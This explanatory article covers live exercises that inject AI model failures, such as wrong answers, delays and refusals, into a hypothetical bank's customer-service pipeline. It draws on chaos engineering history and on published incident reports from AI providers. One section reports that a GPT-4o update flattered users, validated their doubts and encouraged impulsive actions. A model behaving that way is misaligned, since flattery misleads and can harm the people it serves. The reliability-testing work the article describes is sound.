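# Injecting AI failures into live exercises: fault injection and degraded substitute models

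## What is a live AI failure exercise?

A live AI failure exercise is a rehearsal in which an organisation makes an AI model's outputs late, missing or wrong and observes how its software and staff respond. In a discussion-based exercise, such as a tabletop, participants only say what they would do in a failure, and every system keeps working normally. A live exercise uses fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a known fault at a known time to observe what follows. Waiting for faults to occur on their own is a poor substitute. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models exchange messages, notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study that way.

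### The same failure on a card and in the queue

A hypothetical bank receives 20,000 customer messages a day and passes them all through one gateway to a hosted language model, meaning one that an outside company runs on its own machines and the bank reaches over the network. The model sorts each message by subject and drafts a reply, and 40 staff review the drafts before sending them. Each reviewer handles 500 drafts in an eight-hour shift, which leaves a little under a minute per draft.

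Suppose the invented bank rehearses a model failure in a tabletop exercise. A facilitator reads a card aloud: "The model's answers have become unreliable." The head of customer service says her team would write the replies by hand. An engineer says he would switch the gateway to a second model. Somebody asks who has the authority to approve the switch. Nobody is sure, so the group records an action to find out. The discussion is useful, and a participant could even use simple arithmetic to show that writing replies by hand wouldn't work. At five minutes a reply (a guess), 40 people would produce fewer than 4,000 replies a day.

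Now suppose the same bank rehearses the same failure live. At 10:05 on a Tuesday, reviewers start to receive drafts that give customers the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment. The drafts are polite, well formed and about as long as usual, and no error message appears. Only the control team, the few people who know about the exercise and can stop it, can tell which drafts are wrong. They have set up the system to hold back any wrong draft that a reviewer approves.

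Nobody knows what will happen next. The reviewers may approve the drafts after a minute on each. One of them may notice the wrong deadline and keep correcting it until lunch without telling anyone. Her customers would then get the right answer, but the bank still would not know that its model had failed. She may instead report the error to a mailbox whose owner is on leave. If the report reaches the engineer, he or she may find that the second model, which the bank has not used since the spring, rejects the bank's requests. The tabletop exercise skipped all of this because the diagnosis was already written on the card.

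Both the card and the wrong draft are injects, which are events or pieces of information that exercise organisers introduce to make participants respond. With the draft, however, participants have to work out for themselves that something has happened.

A real incident suggests that noticing when an AI's answers have got worse is the hard part. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, gave some users worse answers for weeks while the service kept responding. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for a coming version that accepted much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. A routine change to load balancing then increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users began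 complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly, it wrote, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status notice for the incident, shows that the company was still adding a model to the list of those affected on 12 September.

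At the opening rate of 0.8%, the fictional bank would have 160 affected requests a day, or four of the 500 that each reviewer handles. Not all four would produce a visibly wrong draft, and managers in a tabletop exercise could only guess whether anyone would report them.

Real incidents are also a poor test of how well faults are detected. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* that an incident in production (the systems that serve real customers) has no independently known start time, and that faults nobody detects leave no trace in the records. When organisers inject a fault, they know when it started. They can therefore measure detection latency, the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm or report attributable to it. Over several injections, they can also measure detection coverage, the share of faults that anyone or anything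 detects. Gaikwad's document is an Internet-Draft, a single author's work in progress, and it cites no survey for its claim that operators currently know neither their detection latency nor their coverage. It is about monitoring software alone, but the argument depends only on knowing when the fault began, so it should also hold for 40 reviewers.

### Where a fault can enter

Following one message through the system shows what organisers might break. A customer writes to the invented bank about a payment she does not recognise. The bank's application puts her words in a request, along with standing instructions on tone and policy (the system prompt), settings such as the choice of model, and perhaps earlier messages in the conversation. The request goes to the gateway, which is software that sits between an organisation's applications and the models they use. Microsoft says its AI gateway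 can check credentials, spread requests over several copies of a model, cap usage, log prompts and answers, and reuse a stored answer when a new prompt closely resembles an old one. The gateway forwards the request to the provider's servers, where the model generates a response that returns by the same route. The last stage is downstream use, in which the application reads the subject label from the response, places the message in a queue and shows the draft to a reviewer.

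Computer scientists have an exact vocabulary for trouble along such a path. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a paper of 2004, define three terms:

- A **failure** is the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the established or supposed cause of an error.

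Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because the failure of one component becomes a fault in the next. For example, a bad routing rule in the systems of the invented bank's provider is a fault. It causes an error inside the provider's servers that can't be seen from outside, and the provider's service fails when those servers send out a wrong answer. For the bank, that answer is an external fault, and it puts a wrong draft in the queue. The draft is an error in the bank's own state, and it becomes a failure of the bank only if the reviewer sends it to the customer instead of catching it.

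Organisers at the invented bank can therefore reproduce the wrong answer where it enters the bank's systems, without sabotaging their provider's routing. Gaikwad likewise treats two faults as equivalent if they shift the same measured behaviour in the same way, whatever their mechanism. Where organisers insert the fault still matters, because monitoring software that samples responses after the output filters may miss a fault that those filters have partly removed. If organisers insert wrong drafts after the monitoring software, they test the reviewers but learn nothing about the software except that it cannot detect faults introduced there.

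Faults can also start on the customer's side of the path, even when the model works properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding assistant in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the surrounding application. Engineers lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before answering. They also shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful. The bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing. The third change added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The interface through which other companies call the models was unaffected. The invented bank could cause a similar decline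 in its own assistant with one careless edit to its instructions on tone.

Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by form. A failure can be in timing, when the service arrives too early or too late, or in content, when the information is wrong. Either kind is signalled if a checking mechanism raises a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The wrong card-dispute deadline is an unsignalled content failure, which most people who work on AI systems would call a silent failure. Avižienis and colleagues, however, use that phrase for a service that delivers nothing at all. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the newer sense, in which a service keeps answering and raises no error although its output is wrong. Its experiments replace correct outputs from software tools with plausible, well-formed, wrong ones, and test that case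 separately from time-outs, malformed outputs and other faults that ordinary checks can detect.

### Software, staff and the decision to switch

An exercise may test the software, the staff, or the organisation's decision to switch to a fallback. A fallback is whatever the organisation uses when the normal model is unfit, such as a second model, an older sorting program, or people typing.

Injecting late or missing answers mostly tests software. Many gateways include a circuit breaker, a rule that stops forwarding requests to an unresponsive model. Microsoft offers one, and *Improve LLM backend resiliency with load balancer and circuit breaker rules* (Muiruri, 2025) describes applications that change models automatically when specified events occur. No manager has to decide anything, and engineers can test the mechanism overnight on a copy of the system, without reviewers. But a breaker that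 watches for unresponsive models won't trip on a fluent wrong answer, because that answer arrives on time.

The invented bank relies on its reviewers, or on monitoring software that examines what the drafts contain, to catch wrong content. Testing the reviewers means giving them believable drafts under ordinary time pressure. Other people then decide whether to switch models. Somebody has to judge whether six odd drafts amount to a pattern, have the authority to act, and accept that switching because of a false alarm would also do the bank some harm. One live exercise can cover the whole sequence, but the organisers should record each step separately. If they record only that the bank switched to its second model after 90 minutes, they cannot tell whether the reviewers were slow to notice or the managers were slow to decide, and those problems have quite different remedies.

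### The exercise ladder

Emergency planners have long sorted exercises by how much participants do. The usual American scheme is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency released its current doctrine on 5 February 2020 (FEMA, *NIMS Alert 03-20*, 2020). The programme was still in use in June 2026, when the government invited comment on its proposal to keep collecting the programme's documentation (Federal Register, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

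FEMA (2020) defines seven types of exercise. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based. Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are "operations-based", meaning participants respond in real time. The table shows five of the seven types, each with an adaptation to the invented bank that is not part of FEMA's doctrine.

| Exercise | What participants do | At the invented bank |
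|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, roles and procedures | An engineer explains the gateway and the fallback |
| Tabletop | Discuss a scenario that a facilitator presents | Managers hear the card and talk through a response |
| Drill | Carry out a single function, which evaluators measure against a standard | Engineers switch to the second model against the clock |
| Functional exercise | Direct a response in real time, while organisers usually simulate the movement of people and resources | Managers receive simulated complaints and charts and decide whether to switch |
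| Full-scale exercise | Respond in real time with real people and resources, often across several organisations | Wrong drafts enter the queue, and reviewers, engineers and managers all respond |

An AI failure exercise is live if somebody actually produces a failure, either on production systems or on a copy. This differs slightly from FEMA's distinction between discussion-based and operations-based exercises. The functional exercise in the table is operations-based but not live, because the managers respond to simulated evidence and nobody has altered any model output. Engineers who switch models on cue in a drill are practising a procedure, but the drill becomes live if organisers first make the normal model stop answering.

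FEMA advises running increasingly complex exercises over time, but adds that this does not always mean going through the types in order. A bank that has doubts about its gateway, for example, might sensibly begin with a drill.

### Two techniques and what they cost

Organisers have two main ways to produce the failure. A fault-injecting proxy is software between an application and a model that can delay, block or alter requests and responses. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) works the same way between AI agents and their software tools, and needs no change to the agents. A degraded stand-in is a deliberately worse model that replaces the normal one during an exercise.

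The choice between these two techniques and a discussion depends on realism, operational risk and cost. Realism is how closely what software and staff encounter resembles a real failure, including the lack of any announcement. The wrong draft is much more realistic than the card.

Operational risk is the harm that the exercise may do to customers or the business. Chaos engineers run controlled fault-injection experiments, usually in production, to test a stated hypothesis about resilience. But Gaikwad would confine faults in model behaviour to a test environment isolated from production traffic, because real users would otherwise receive unsafe, unfounded or wrongly refused answers. The invented bank's exercise falls between these approaches. It uses live drafts but holds them before sending, so its safety depends entirely on the hold.

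An exercise can take staff time and engineering work, and delay ordinary business. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* says a full-scale exercise needs more support than any other type. At the invented bank, a two-hour tabletop for eight managers takes 16 hours of staff time. A one-hour exercise in which all 40 reviewers work on a copy of the queue takes 40 hours, plus the engineers' time to build the copy. It also leaves about 2,500 real messages unanswered, if messages arrive evenly over an eight-hour day.

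## How did companies come to break their own live software on purpose?

Companies began breaking their own live software because their engineers had concluded that parts of it would fail anyway and wanted to be watching when that happened. The practice developed at large internet businesses in the 2000s, before any of them relied on language models.

### GameDay at Amazon

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter whose official title at Amazon was Master of Disaster, created GameDay, the company's programme of deliberate failures. Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues describe its origins in the 2012 discussion *Learning to Embrace Failure*. Around 2003, Amazon's failures were getting bigger and more complex as its sites grew. The company could spend whatever it took to make its machines more reliable, or accept that machines fail and practise coping. Executives backed the second course early. Robbins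 says it helped that a few big outages had made people willing to try something different. He argued that failures are unavoidable, but a company can often choose when to learn from them.

"Game day" has since become a general term for a scheduled session in which a team causes a failure and practises the response. Amazon began planning with company-wide briefings that announced the scale of the exercise, such as the loss of a whole data centre. Teams usually had a few months to prepare, but they did not know which data centre would be lost or exactly when. Robbins expected them to spend those months removing single points of failure, meaning components whose loss brings down everything that depends on them, so some of the benefit came before the exercise began.

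The organisers then cut the power to a real facility and let its systems fail. Staff usually got a notification through the normal incident process and then followed their own procedures. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute, and the organisers posed as facilities workers and phoned the operations staff with updates. He wanted this realism because it exposed what he calls latent defects, which appear only after a failure happens. For instance, a monitoring system that engineers need for the recovery may fail along with the facility.

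Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's equivalent programme, says that in the review participants file a bug report on everything they find broken, including procedures, and the organisers spend a couple of weeks turning the reports into a prioritised list of repairs. She says her team can close 80 to 85% of the issues with little effort, and she counts a test as a success only if everything works when they repeat it. Departments where earlier outages had led to "hunts for the guilty" were the most reluctant to take part.

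### Chaos Monkey

Netflix wanted failures to happen far more often than game days allowed. It had moved its systems to Amazon's cloud, where it rented virtual servers, called instances, that could disappear without warning. *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* quotes John Ciancutti of Netflix, who said in December 2010 that one of the first systems Netflix engineers built in Amazon's cloud was Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down running instances at random.

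*The Antifragile Organization* (Tseitlin, 2013) describes how the program works. It looks up every running service in a registry. Once an hour, it picks instances at random, with a probability that each service's owners can change, and shuts down any it picks through Amazon's ordinary controls. These instances are serving real customers when they are shut down. Owners can opt their service out or ask for an email whenever they lose an instance, though most don't ask because the losses are so common and do no harm.

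Chaos Monkey runs only in working hours, when engineers are at their desks. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check that the spare has air and that you remember how to fit it. That would be expensive and tedious with a car, but a cloud instance costs almost nothing to replace.

Netflix expected regular small failures to change how engineers build, mainly by changing their incentives. Consider a service that keeps the only copy of a customer's half-finished request on one instance. Its engineer has little reason to prioritize a redesign if that instance is likely to fail once in three years, but the redesign becomes urgent if the instance may disappear on any weekday. Tseitlin adds that engineers at Netflix also operate the services they write, so they have to get up in the night when one breaks. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues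 (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that every engineer at the company now routinely designs services to survive the loss of an instance. They all worked at Netflix, and they give no figures for this.

Netflix went on to build or plan a set of tools called the "Simian Army". Latency Monkey delays messages between services. Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of an Amazon availability zone, which is roughly a data centre, and Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers simulate its loss by redirecting customers to other regions.

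### From breaking things to running experiments

Basiri and colleagues set out a stricter method than shutting down a server and waiting for complaints. It starts with a steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally. Netflix uses stream starts per second, the number of customers who successfully begin a video each second, which varies slowly and predictably over a day. The engineers prefer it to internal measures such as processor load because it shows directly whether the service is working for customers.

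The experimenters next hypothesize that the steady state will hold even when something breaks. They try to disprove this by comparing customers who get the fault with customers who don't.

The fault should imitate a real-world event, such as a crashed server, a slow network, a malformed response or a surge in traffic. Past outages are an obvious source of ideas. Small faults deserve attention too, because a study that Basiri and colleagues cite attributed 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

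The experiment should then run in production, because some failures arise only between services. For example, a service may briefly return an error, which a cache stores by mistake and serves to every later user. Testing each service separately would miss this. A full copy of the system might reveal it, but *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that the scale and complexity of production are very hard to reproduce. Simulated customers also don't behave quite like real ones.

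Experimenters should also automate the test and keep repeating it. Netflix's engineers change its software and settings hundreds of times a day, so a result from months ago may no longer hold.

Much of Basiri and colleagues' advice concerns limiting harm, though this is not one of their four numbered principles. They confine some faults to a subset of customers, which reduces the blast radius, meaning the users, transactions and systems that a fault can affect. They may also stop an experiment early if internal measures look bad, even when stream starts have not changed. Tseitlin writes that Netflix tried each new monkey in a test environment, then for a few months on services that had volunteered, and only then on every service that had not opted out.

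### The bookmarks experiment

A standard example is Netflix's bookmarks service, which records where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to start a film, though perhaps from the beginning. The hypothesis is that its failure will not meaningfully affect stream starts.

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe an experiment on Netflix's automated platform. The platform picks 1% of active users at random for the fault and another 1% for comparison. It sends each group's requests to its own small set of servers, so that the two groups differ only in the fault. For the first group, every call to the bookmarks service returns an error. The engineers then compare how many streams each group starts.

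Netflix keeps its real counts private, so these numbers are invented. Suppose all customers together start 1,000 streams a second. Each group then starts about 10 a second, or 12,000 in 20 minutes. If the starts are independent, the two totals will typically differ by about 155, the square root of 24,000, by chance alone. Chance could therefore easily explain a shortfall of 60 in the group with the fault. A shortfall of 900 would be almost six times the typical difference, and the engineers would have to conclude that viewers need the bookmarks service after all. Perhaps the application waits so long for the missing bookmark that people give up.

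By the same arithmetic, a severe fault can go unnoticed if it affects few viewers. Suppose the fault stops one brand of television from playing anything, and 0.2% of viewers own that brand. The group would lose 24 starts, far too few to notice. Basiri and colleagues report this difficulty with small groups of devices in their 2019 paper. Counting errors instead of successes helps a little, but a single device that keeps failing and retrying can raise a false alarm.

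### Does the practice reduce outages?

The best measured evidence concerns defects in a live system. The automated experiments in the 2019 paper found several time limits that engineers had set wrongly, and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, a delay of about 900 milliseconds tied up all the threads that handled calls to another service. The software then gave everyone the fallback response for a while, even those whose calls would have succeeded. The remedy was a shorter time limit. The paper gives no outage rates before and after the experiments, so readers cannot tell from it how many outages the repairs prevented.

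It also describes an experiment that showed the system coped well when a particular service returned errors. Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the internal directory that other services use to find them, a kind of fault the experiment had not tested.

Most of the other evidence is company testimony:

- SiliconANGLE (2012) quotes Netflix's statement that Chaos Monkey had ended more than 65,000 instances in production and testing, mostly without anyone noticing.
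- InfoQ (2014) carries the company's account of a weekend when Amazon had to restart about a tenth of its machines. Of Netflix's 2,700 or so production database servers, 218 restarted and 22 failed to come back. Software replaced the 22 with very little human help, and Netflix reported no downtime.
- Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, credits the Simian Army for Netflix's few minutes of downtime in an Amazon outage of September 2015 that cost other companies several hours.

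The restart weekend is the most persuasive of these because it involved the loss of individual machines, which Chaos Monkey rehearses. But Netflix had also designed its systems with spare servers and automatic replacement, and no one can say how that design would have fared without Chaos Monkey. The 2015 comparison is weaker still, since the other companies may have had fewer engineers or no second region to fall back on. Netflix's success was also uneven. SiliconANGLE (2012) reports that Netflix said its monkeys worked extremely well during a storm that year, although unhealthy servers had stayed on the list of available ones and took a large amount of traffic.

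A survey finding that companies which run chaos experiments have fewer outages would not show that the experiments were the cause. A sensible company would not run Chaos Monkey on a system that collapses when one server dies, so the companies that experiment most probably had sturdy systems already. A better study would compare outages in similar services that adopted the practice at different times, preferably in random order. Netflix enrolled volunteers gradually, which came fairly close to that design, but Tseitlin reports no such comparison.

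### When the server answers promptly and wrongly

A dead server is easy to recognise because it stops responding and other software records an error. A replacement then takes over. Tseitlin concedes that a server that is unhealthy but still working is harder to detect and to withstand, which is why Netflix built Latency Monkey. The failures he has in mind still show up in ordinary monitoring, for example as slower responses or a higher error rate, whereas a silent failure in a language model may not.

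Suppose the invented bank runs a game day like Netflix's. The steady state is the number of replies that reviewers approve, normally 2,500 an hour, and the hypothesis is that this number will hold when the hosted model fails. At 10:00 the engineers block all requests to the model. Drafts stop arriving and errors appear on the dashboard. If the fallback doesn't work, the number of approved replies falls within minutes, which disproves the hypothesis.

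On another day the engineers leave the model running and insert the wrong card-dispute deadline. Request rates, response times and error codes stay normal. If the reviewers don't notice, approvals continue at 2,500 an hour and the test doesn't refute the hypothesis, even though every customer with a disputed payment would have received the wrong deadline.

Netflix can detect failures by counting stream starts because customers who can't play a film don't start a stream. But someone who receives a wrong deadline in a polite email has no reason to behave differently until it is too late. When chaos engineers test AI models, their steady state therefore has to include a measure of whether the outputs are correct, such as the share of drafts with no serious mistake. This is an inference from how the method works for servers, and measuring correctness takes much more work than counting stream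 starts.

More invented figures illustrate how much staff time it takes to detect a fault. Suppose 2% of the bank's drafts normally contain a serious mistake, and 3% of messages concern disputed card payments. A fault that spoils every draft about a disputed payment then raises the overall error rate to about 5%. If checkers grade 400 randomly chosen drafts, they will find about eight bad ones on a normal day and about 20 during the fault. An alarm set to go off at 14 bad drafts would catch the fault more than nine times in ten and go off falsely about 3% of the time. At three minutes a draft, the grading takes 20 hours of staff time. To finish within an hour, the bank would need 20 checkers, half the number of people it employs to review the drafts.

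Checking only the drafts about disputed payments would take far less time. One person could check 20 of them in an hour, and during the fault all 20 would be wrong. However, this works only if somebody has already guessed where the fault will be.

There are other shortcuts. The bank could count how often reviewers correct a draft, which costs almost nothing, but that number won't change if the reviewers miss the fault, and the exercise is meant to find out whether they do. It could send the model a fixed set of test messages with known answers every few minutes. These would catch the wrong deadline only if one of them included a question about it and the organisers had inserted the fault where it also affected test messages. The bank could also pay for a second model to grade every draft, but it would then have to check how often the grader was wrong.

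Whichever measure it chooses, the bank has to start measuring before the exercise, because an error rate of 5% means little unless the bank knows its usual rate. Grading 400 drafts a day for five ordinary days would take reviewers 100 hours, two and a half times as long as they would spend on a one-hour exercise.

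## How is an AI failure described precisely enough to imitate?

To build an exercise, an engineer needs a fault model, which specifies the failure to imitate more precisely than an instruction like "make the model worse". A fault model has seven parts. The entry point is the place on a message's path where the fault begins, and the affected share is the proportion of requests it affects. The type is the kind of failure, such as a late or wrong answer, and the magnitude is how bad the failure is. The onset is when the fault starts, the duration is how long it lasts, and the time profile is how it grows, or comes and goes.

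Affected share is easy to confuse with magnitude. Suppose a fault touches 10% of the invented bank's requests and puts a serious mistake in half of those drafts. The affected share is 10%, but the overall error rate rises by only about five percentage points. If two engineers each build "a 10% fault", one exercise could therefore have twice as many wrong drafts as the other.

Gaikwad distinguishes three time profiles. A step fault starts at full strength and stays there. A ramp grows steadily from zero, so an alarm that compares each day with the day before may never go off. An intermittent fault switches on and off. With a period of ten minutes and a duty cycle of 0.3, it is present for three minutes in every ten, and an engineer who retries a failed request during the other seven may conclude that the problem has gone away. In *ChaosLLM*, a 2025 paper on injecting faults into AI agents,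 Iannillo used faults that lasted for a whole run, and concedes that brief ones would interact with an agent's retry rules in ways that these experiments could not reveal.

### Defining a fault by what it changes

The time profiles come from Gaikwad's Internet-Draft of August 2026, which expires on 12 February 2027. The draft is one author's work in progress and not a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

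Gaikwad defines a behaviour fault as a controlled, reversible change that moves a measured indicator, such as the share of requests a model declines, away from its usual level. The draft has four classes of fault:

- A refusal shift changes the share of requests that the model declines. The invented bank's model might stop drafting replies to customers who mention fraud.
- Groundedness degradation changes the share of responses that the supplied context does not support. The wrong card-dispute deadline belongs here if the bank's request included the right one.
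- Policy filter degradation changes the share of responses that break a declared policy and still get out, such as drafts promising refunds that a filter should have blocked.
- Version-scoped degradation is any of these in one version of a model while other versions on the same system behave normally.

Ordinary errors can also be limited to one model version. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status notice from 27 November, describes elevated errors on requests to that one model.

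Gaikwad's rule that the cause of a fault doesn't matter works well for testing software that watches a single indicator, but less well for testing people who have to find out what went wrong, because real causes have side effects. In the spring of 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding assistant kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster than expected. An engineer could have followed that clue, but an injected fault that only makes the assistant forgetful would not provide it.

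Gaikwad also sets conditions for measuring detection. Organisers must decide before the first trial what counts as a detection, since otherwise they could pick whichever alarm went off early. A fault that nobody detects has no detection latency, so organisers must report coverage, the share of faults detected, alongside latency. Monitoring software that detects only one fault in ten may detect that one very quickly. Coverage means little without the magnitude of the faults, because large faults are easier to detect. A sensitive alarm is also of little use if it goes off when nothing is wrong.

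*Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a companion draft with the same expiry date, requires at least 20 trials for each combination of fault, magnitude, profile and request volume. Even with 20 trials, software that misses one fault in ten would catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The invented bank also can't repeat an exercise 20 times on the same reviewers without teaching them what to look for, so it will get only a few detection latencies and a rough estimate of coverage.

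The companion draft treats a fault as indistinguishable from normal variation if its magnitude is less than twice the indicator's usual standard deviation. If the bank grades 400 drafts at a time and 2% normally contain a serious mistake, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. A fault that adds less than 1.4 percentage points would then be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

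### Which failures are easy to imitate?

The table lists failures from easiest to hardest to imitate. The order is a judgement, based mainly on how much organisers have to know about the content of each message.

| Failure | What the bank receives | How to state its size | What imitation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Nothing, or an error | Share of requests that fail | No knowledge of the message |
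| Delay | The normal answer, late | Seconds added | Delays that vary as real ones do |
| Rate limit | A notice that the bank has sent too many requests | Requests accepted per minute | The provider's own error code and waiting time |
| Truncated stream | The beginning of an answer | Point at which the text stops | A cut where the application might mishandle it |
| Changed format | A full answer with, say, the subject label renamed | Share of responses altered | A guess at what the provider might change |
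| More refusals | A polite refusal to draft a reply | Percentage points added to the refusal rate | Believable wording, on messages the model might really decline |
| Unsupported claims | A fluent draft that goes beyond the bank's documents | Percentage points added to the unsupported share | Knowledge of what the documents contain |
| Plausible wrong answers | A fluent draft with a mistake in it | Percentage points added to the error rate | A suitable mistake for each message, and somebody to confirm that it is one |

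Iannillo's results suggest that organisers who scramble some text to save effort would make the test too easy. The experiments gave simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, to agents, which are programs in which a model calls software tools. The agents were built on three models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When a tool returned obvious nonsense, the agents gave a wrong final answer without any warning in 7 of 45 runs. When Iannillo only changed a number slightly or altered a character, they did so in 24 of 45 (the total in the paper's results table, although its text gives 26). These were tiny tasks with faulty tools, and a bank's reviewers may do better or worse, though anyone can spot a draft full of random letters.

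### Incidents that providers have described

Outages are the simplest incidents to copy. OpenAI (2026) describes one on 14 July in which a routing change overloaded part of its capacity, and some people using ChatGPT on the web got errors or time-outs for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traces another, on 25 July, to an incompatible configuration update. That outage also affected the API that other companies' software uses, and it came in two periods of about 51 and 34 minutes, more than an hour and a half apart. A customer that switched back to its normal model after the first period would have had to switch away again.

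Incidents in which the answers got worse lasted much longer. In 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% at its worst. The bug had been active for 30 days when the company deployed a fix on 4 September, and the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding assistant during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too.

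Anthropic gives no share for the other two bugs. One made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. The other, in software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, could exclude the most probable next word from a model's choices. The same prompt might work perfectly once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change that triggered this bug on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another. Growing complaints from users prompted the investigation that uncovered all three bugs.

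A fault can also be a change in a model's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, a process that took about 24 hours. The company does not say how many conversations the change affected. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which indicates the update's possible reach but not how many people it harmed.

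Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring, which included user feedback. None of Gaikwad's four classes covers flattery. The draft allows additional classes, but each needs an indicator, so anyone who wants to inject flattery must first find a way to measure it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

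The closest comparable report from 2026 is Anthropic's account of the three changes to its coding assistant. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, from 4 March to 7 April, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and the instruction to write shorter answers lasted four. Anthropic doesn't say what share of users each change affected. It credits users who reported problems or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. InfoQ (2026) explains that Anthropic's own staff had been using different builds. Few customers would have the records or the patience for the outside audit that InfoQ also describes, in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first towards editing first.

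User feedback helped expose the worse answers in all three reports, which is a good reason to include reviewers in an exercise. But the reports are a biased sample, because providers cannot write about faults that nobody has noticed. Those faults may be smaller, rarer or concentrated among people who don't complain.

### A complete fault model for the invented bank

The 2025 routing bug is good to copy because Anthropic published its dates and the share of requests it affected. The company did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the invented bank has to choose the type and magnitude of the degradation, as well as compress a month of failures into a one-day exercise.

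| Part | Value at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The hosted model's response, just before it reaches the gateway |
| Affected share | 0.8% of conversations, rising to 16% |
| Selection | At random, but an affected conversation stays affected |
| Type | Plausible wrong answer: a wrong deadline, fee or document requirement, with no error message |
| Magnitude | A serious mistake in half of the affected drafts, against the usual 2% |
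| Time profile | Two steps, the second much larger |
| Onset | Tuesday at 10:00 |
| Duration | Four hours at 0.8%, then two hours at 16% |
| What counts as detection | The first report or alarm that identifies wrong content in the drafts |

During the first four hours, the bank receives 10,000 messages. The fault affects about 80 of them and causes serious mistakes in 40 drafts, one for each reviewer. About 200 drafts would have contained serious mistakes anyway. The overall error rate rises by about 0.4 percentage points, far too little to notice in a sample of 400. In the next two hours, 5,000 messages arrive and the fault causes serious mistakes in about 400 drafts, or ten for each reviewer. The error rate is now almost eight points above normal, which should be easy to notice in a sample of 400.

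Suppose a reviewer reports the problem at 14:25. Gaikwad measures detection latency from the onset, which gives four hours and 25 minutes. The organisers should also record that the report came only 25 minutes after the second step. Otherwise their colleagues may conclude that the reviewers were inattentive all morning, when each had seen only about one injected mistake.

The organisers also have to check that the fault they produced matches the one they specified. Gaikwad would discard any trial in which the fault's actual magnitude differed from the intended one by more than 10%. Stored answers are a likely cause of such a mismatch, because the fault will be smaller than planned if the bank's gateway reuses old, correct drafts. Worse, the gateway might store a wrong draft during the exercise and serve it to customers the next day. Gaikwad requires organisers to switch off this reuse or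 choose requests that don't trigger it, though he would permit the test only in an environment isolated from production.

### When errors cluster

Gaikwad defines a fault by its indicator, magnitude and profile, but not by which requests go wrong. The version-scoped class limits a fault to one model version, but no class limits it to a topic, a language or a group of customers. Real errors often cluster in such ways. For example, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

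Failures can cluster strongly in a small share of traffic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures from one version to the next, without the sudden drop in an evaluation that usually exposes a bug. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that 66.7% of the goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic in which users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. That traffic therefore produced them at nearly 80 times the rate of the rest. An exercise that spread the same number of mentions evenly would show too few to users of the Nerdy personality and too many to everyone else.

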